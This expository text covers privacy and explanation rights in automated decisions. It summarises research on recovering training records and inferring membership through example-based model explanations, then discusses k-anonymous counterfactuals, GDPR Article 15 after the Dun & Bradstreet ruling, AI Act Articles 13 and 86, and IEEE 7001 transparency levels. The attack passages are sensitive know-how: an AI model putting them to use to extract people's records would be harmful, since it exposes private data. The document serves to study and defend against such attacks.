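A decision record usually contains less about the company and more about the user. The course agent's records show which skills each client lacks, and a client might not want its competitors to know that it is training 50 people in Python. SAMI's data include students' hobbies and home cities. Showing these details only to the person they concern is harmless, but an employee or an intruder could read any stored record. Deleting records sooner reduces that danger but also shortens the time in which anyone can ask for an explanation.

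Precedents create a different problem because the explainer shows one person's record to another. The drinkers' data came from people leaving a pub. Suppose someone who was there knows a friend's build, what she ate, how much she drank and how long she stayed. If her case is in the case base and he enters these details in a program that shows the nearest case, it will probably show him hers, because no other record would match the details better. He would then learn her alcohol level, even if her name had been removed.

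### Recovering training data from examples

Shokri and colleagues measured how much an attacker could learn from explanations. They mainly studied membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a person's record tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. The answer can be sensitive. For example, if a model was trained only on the records of one clinic's patients, membership shows that the person was a patient there.

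When an explanation gives the importance of each feature, the attacker has to infer from small statistical differences whether a record was in the training data. Explanations that show training examples make this much easier. Shokri and colleagues tested the method of Koh and Liang, which shows the training records whose removal would most change a prediction. A training record often has a large influence on its own prediction, so the attacker submits a record and checks whether the explanation includes it. If it does, the record was certainly in the training data.

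The experiments used logistic regressions, a simple type of model, trained on three datasets, and each experiment was repeated ten times. The table shows how often a training record appeared in its own explanation, and how many records an attacker recovered without already having them in a second, more ambitious attack.

| Training data | Records | Appeared when one example was shown | Appeared when five were shown | Recovered by the second attack, on average |
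|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 16% | 24% | 1,790 (99.4%) |
| Hospital patients | 2,000 | 33% | 63% | 81.1 (4.0%) |
| Adults' incomes | 2,000 | 10% | 21% | 91.5 (4.6%) |

Because a few unusual records dominate the explanations, random queries soon keep returning the same ones. In the second attack, the attacker finds inputs that the records already recovered do not influence and queries the model there, so the explanation has to include a new one. Each discovery reduces the space left to search by one dimension, so the number of features limits how many records he can find. The photographs had 2,048 features, more than the number of records, so he could recover nearly all the records. The hospital data had only 127 features and the income data 104.

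For data with few features, a simpler attack did better. The attacker submits each record he receives as a new query, then does the same with the records that come back. This typically recovers slightly more records than the largest group that lead to one another. That group averaged 228 records (11 per cent) for the hospital data and 167 (8 per cent) for the income data.

Shokri and colleagues recovered nearly all the photographs, but they used as many queries per record as there were features, so 1,790 records required about 1,790 × 2,048 ≈ 3.7 million queries. Limiting each user to 100 explanations a day would make this attack impractical, but it would not stop someone from checking a single person's record, which takes one query. The models and data sets were also small. In larger data sets, a smaller share of records appeared in their own explanations, though the total number still rose.

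Unusual people can face a higher risk. Children under ten made up 0.2 per cent of the hospital data, or about four patients in each training set, and all of them appeared in their own explanations when the method showed five examples. In the income data, however, Black people appeared slightly less often than average, and people under 20 hardly ever appeared. Shokri and colleagues still found the results troubling, because one purpose of explanations is to protect minorities from biased decisions.

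They concluded that example-based methods are useful but cannot be considered safe. They mentioned training methods that limit what a model retains about any one person, but the effect of those methods on explanations was unknown. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews later research on the risks and protections.

*The Privacy Issue of Counterfactual Explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2022) proposes protecting privacy by making each counterfactual fit at least *k* people, so that a reader cannot tell which of them it describes. With *k* = 5, the course agent might tell the manager that five clients with 200 to 500 employees asked for SQL and Python, and that B suited them, instead of showing her one client with 312 employees. With less detail, she can no longer check how closely any one client resembles her company. Goethals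 and colleagues found that protecting only the explanations preserved their quality better than applying the same treatment to the whole data set.

### From system functionality to specific decisions in privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general account of the system or an explanation of the specific decision.

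In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) distinguished explanations of system functionality from explanations of specific decisions. The first kind covers a system's logic, how it generally works and what consequences to expect. The second gives the reasons and individual circumstances behind one result. These correspond closely to design-based and episodic explanations. Wachter and colleagues also pointed out that before a decision is made, a company can explain only how the system works.

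They argued that the GDPR guarantees only explanations of how a system works in general. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to inform people when obtaining their data, which is usually before any decision is made. Article 15, which lets people request information later, uses the same words, so it should cover the same information. Article 22 lets people contest an automated decision but does not mention a right to have it explained. Recital 71 mentions such an explanation, but recitals only help to interpret a law and do not create rights.

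The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, reached a different conclusion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It claimed trade secrecy allowed it to withhold the rest.

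An Austrian court had already ruled that this was not enough, and a second court had to decide what the agency must disclose. The second court had seen clear signs that the agency's account was false. The information the agency gave CK, including her score, showed very good credit, but the actual assessment had led to her being refused. A general statement about weighting could not have revealed this contradiction.

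The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of its result. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The Court reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for them. It also relied on recital 71, which Wachter and colleagues had considered too weak to support such a right.

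The Court also ruled that a company cannot satisfy the duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company would therefore fail to comply if it disclosed a complete scoring rule or a complete decision record without selecting what matters. The Court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result.

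Suppose a lender gives points for income, payment history and time at the current address, and requires 60 points. An applicant receives 15, 35 and 5, a total of 55. She could not tell from the formula alone which score was too low. A useful explanation could be "You were five points short. Two more years at your address would have earned them." To write it, the lender needs both its rule and her data.

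The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation based on an outdated design model would not be enough, even if it matched the company's documentation. The judgment does not require a particular kind of record, but a company that has kept neither the applicant's data nor the version of the rule it used will struggle to show what it applied to her.

### Who checks an explanation that contains secrets

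The Austrian court wanted CK to be able to check the agency's explanation, and appointed an expert to say what she would need to do so. The expert asked for her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. He also wanted a list of scores that the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. If the disclosed formula reproduced those scores, CK would have good evidence that the agency used it.

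This use of past cases is unusual because they test an explanation rather than serving as one. It would also give CK information about other people. The Court of Justice held that a company which believes the information includes trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A country may not make it a general rule to refuse access that would compromise a trade secret, as Austrian law had done.

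A company can sometimes withhold its formula or another customer's record from the person who asks, but it cannot be the only judge of whether that is justified. This protects the person better than asking them to trust the company, although it depends on the authority having enough time and expertise to check.

The right applies only to decisions that a machine makes alone, using personal data, and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It would normally not cover a training manager who receives a recommendation for her company and decides for herself. An employee would have a stronger case if an agent automatically excluded her from training she needed for promotion.

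### Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's law on AI, makes a similar distinction by giving different duties to the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. These duties concern "high-risk" systems, including many that companies use for recruitment, education or credit assessment.

Article 13 requires the provider to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight, and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs. These instructions mostly explain the system's design, and they are written for the company that uses the system rather than the person it affects. The provider can write nearly all of them before the system makes its first decision.

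Article 86 of the Act gives the affected person a right to an explanation from the deployer. The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right in the GDPR case, this right also covers decisions that a human made with the system's help. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

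If a bank employee refuses a loan after reading an AI system's score, a description of the system can explain its general role in loan decisions, but not what the applicant scored or whether the employee relied on the score. The bank would need a record of both the score and the employee's decision, and the system's log might include only the score.

According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many duties for high-risk systems. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes its changes partly to delays in preparing the technical standards that providers need. For the systems in Annex III, the postponed duties, including those in Article 13, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that fall under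 certain EU product-safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028.

Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, on remedies, and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Article 13's new date does not necessarily apply to this right, so anyone who wants to use it before December 2027 needs to check the timetable in the amended Article 113. Even if the right already applies, deployers may not yet have the instructions and logs that would help them answer requests.

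The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. An applicant who is refused may still get no explanation from these logs, because they could list the time and the output but omit the reason. The company may also have deleted them if the applicant asks after eight months.

### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

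IEEE 7001-2021 is a voluntary standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Developers can use it to specify how transparent an autonomous system should be on a scale from 0 to 5, with separate requirements for groups such as users and accident investigators.

For users, level 1 requires documentation of how the system works, and level 2 adds interactive training material. At level 3, users can ask why the system has just done something and get an immediate explanation. At level 4, they can ask what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 requires a continuous explanation that adapts to their needs. The scale moves from general accounts to specific actions, then partly back toward the general, because a "what if" question may concern a situation that has never occurred.

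The course agent could reach level 2 with a manual and some practice requests. It would need at least a temporary record of its last recommendation to reach level 3. Level 4 requires a scoring rule that the explainer can run on new inputs, and a written description of the rule alone might not be precise enough.

The laws do not use the terms "design model" or "decision record", so the table compares what a company would probably need in practice to meet these requirements.

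| Requirement | Could a design account be enough? | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 13 and 14: information when a company obtains data | Usually | Nothing about a decision, if none exists yet |
| GDPR Article 15, after C-203/22 | No | The person's data, the rule applied and the result |
| AI Act Article 13 | For most of the instructions | Output that deployers can interpret |
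| AI Act Article 86 | Only for the system's general role | The main elements of the particular decision |
| IEEE 7001, user levels 1 and 2 | Yes | Training material for level 2 |
| IEEE 7001, user level 3 | No | A record of recent behaviour |
| IEEE 7001, user level 4 | If the explainer can run it | The current inputs, if the question starts from them |
| IEEE 7001, user level 5 | No | A continuously updated record |

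None of these requirements makes a company show one customer another customer's case, but EU guidelines that the Court of Justice cites recommend "real, tangible examples" of what automated processing may mean for a person. A company could often follow that recommendation by describing an invented customer, which avoids revealing a real customer's information.

A company does not have to store a finished explanation of every decision. For a fixed scoring rule, it can keep the inputs, the result and the software version, and reconstruct the explanation if someone asks. Reconstruction is less reliable for an agent built on a language model, because a rerun may produce a different answer. The company would have to keep the original log, including the personal data in it, for as long as it expects people to contest the decision.
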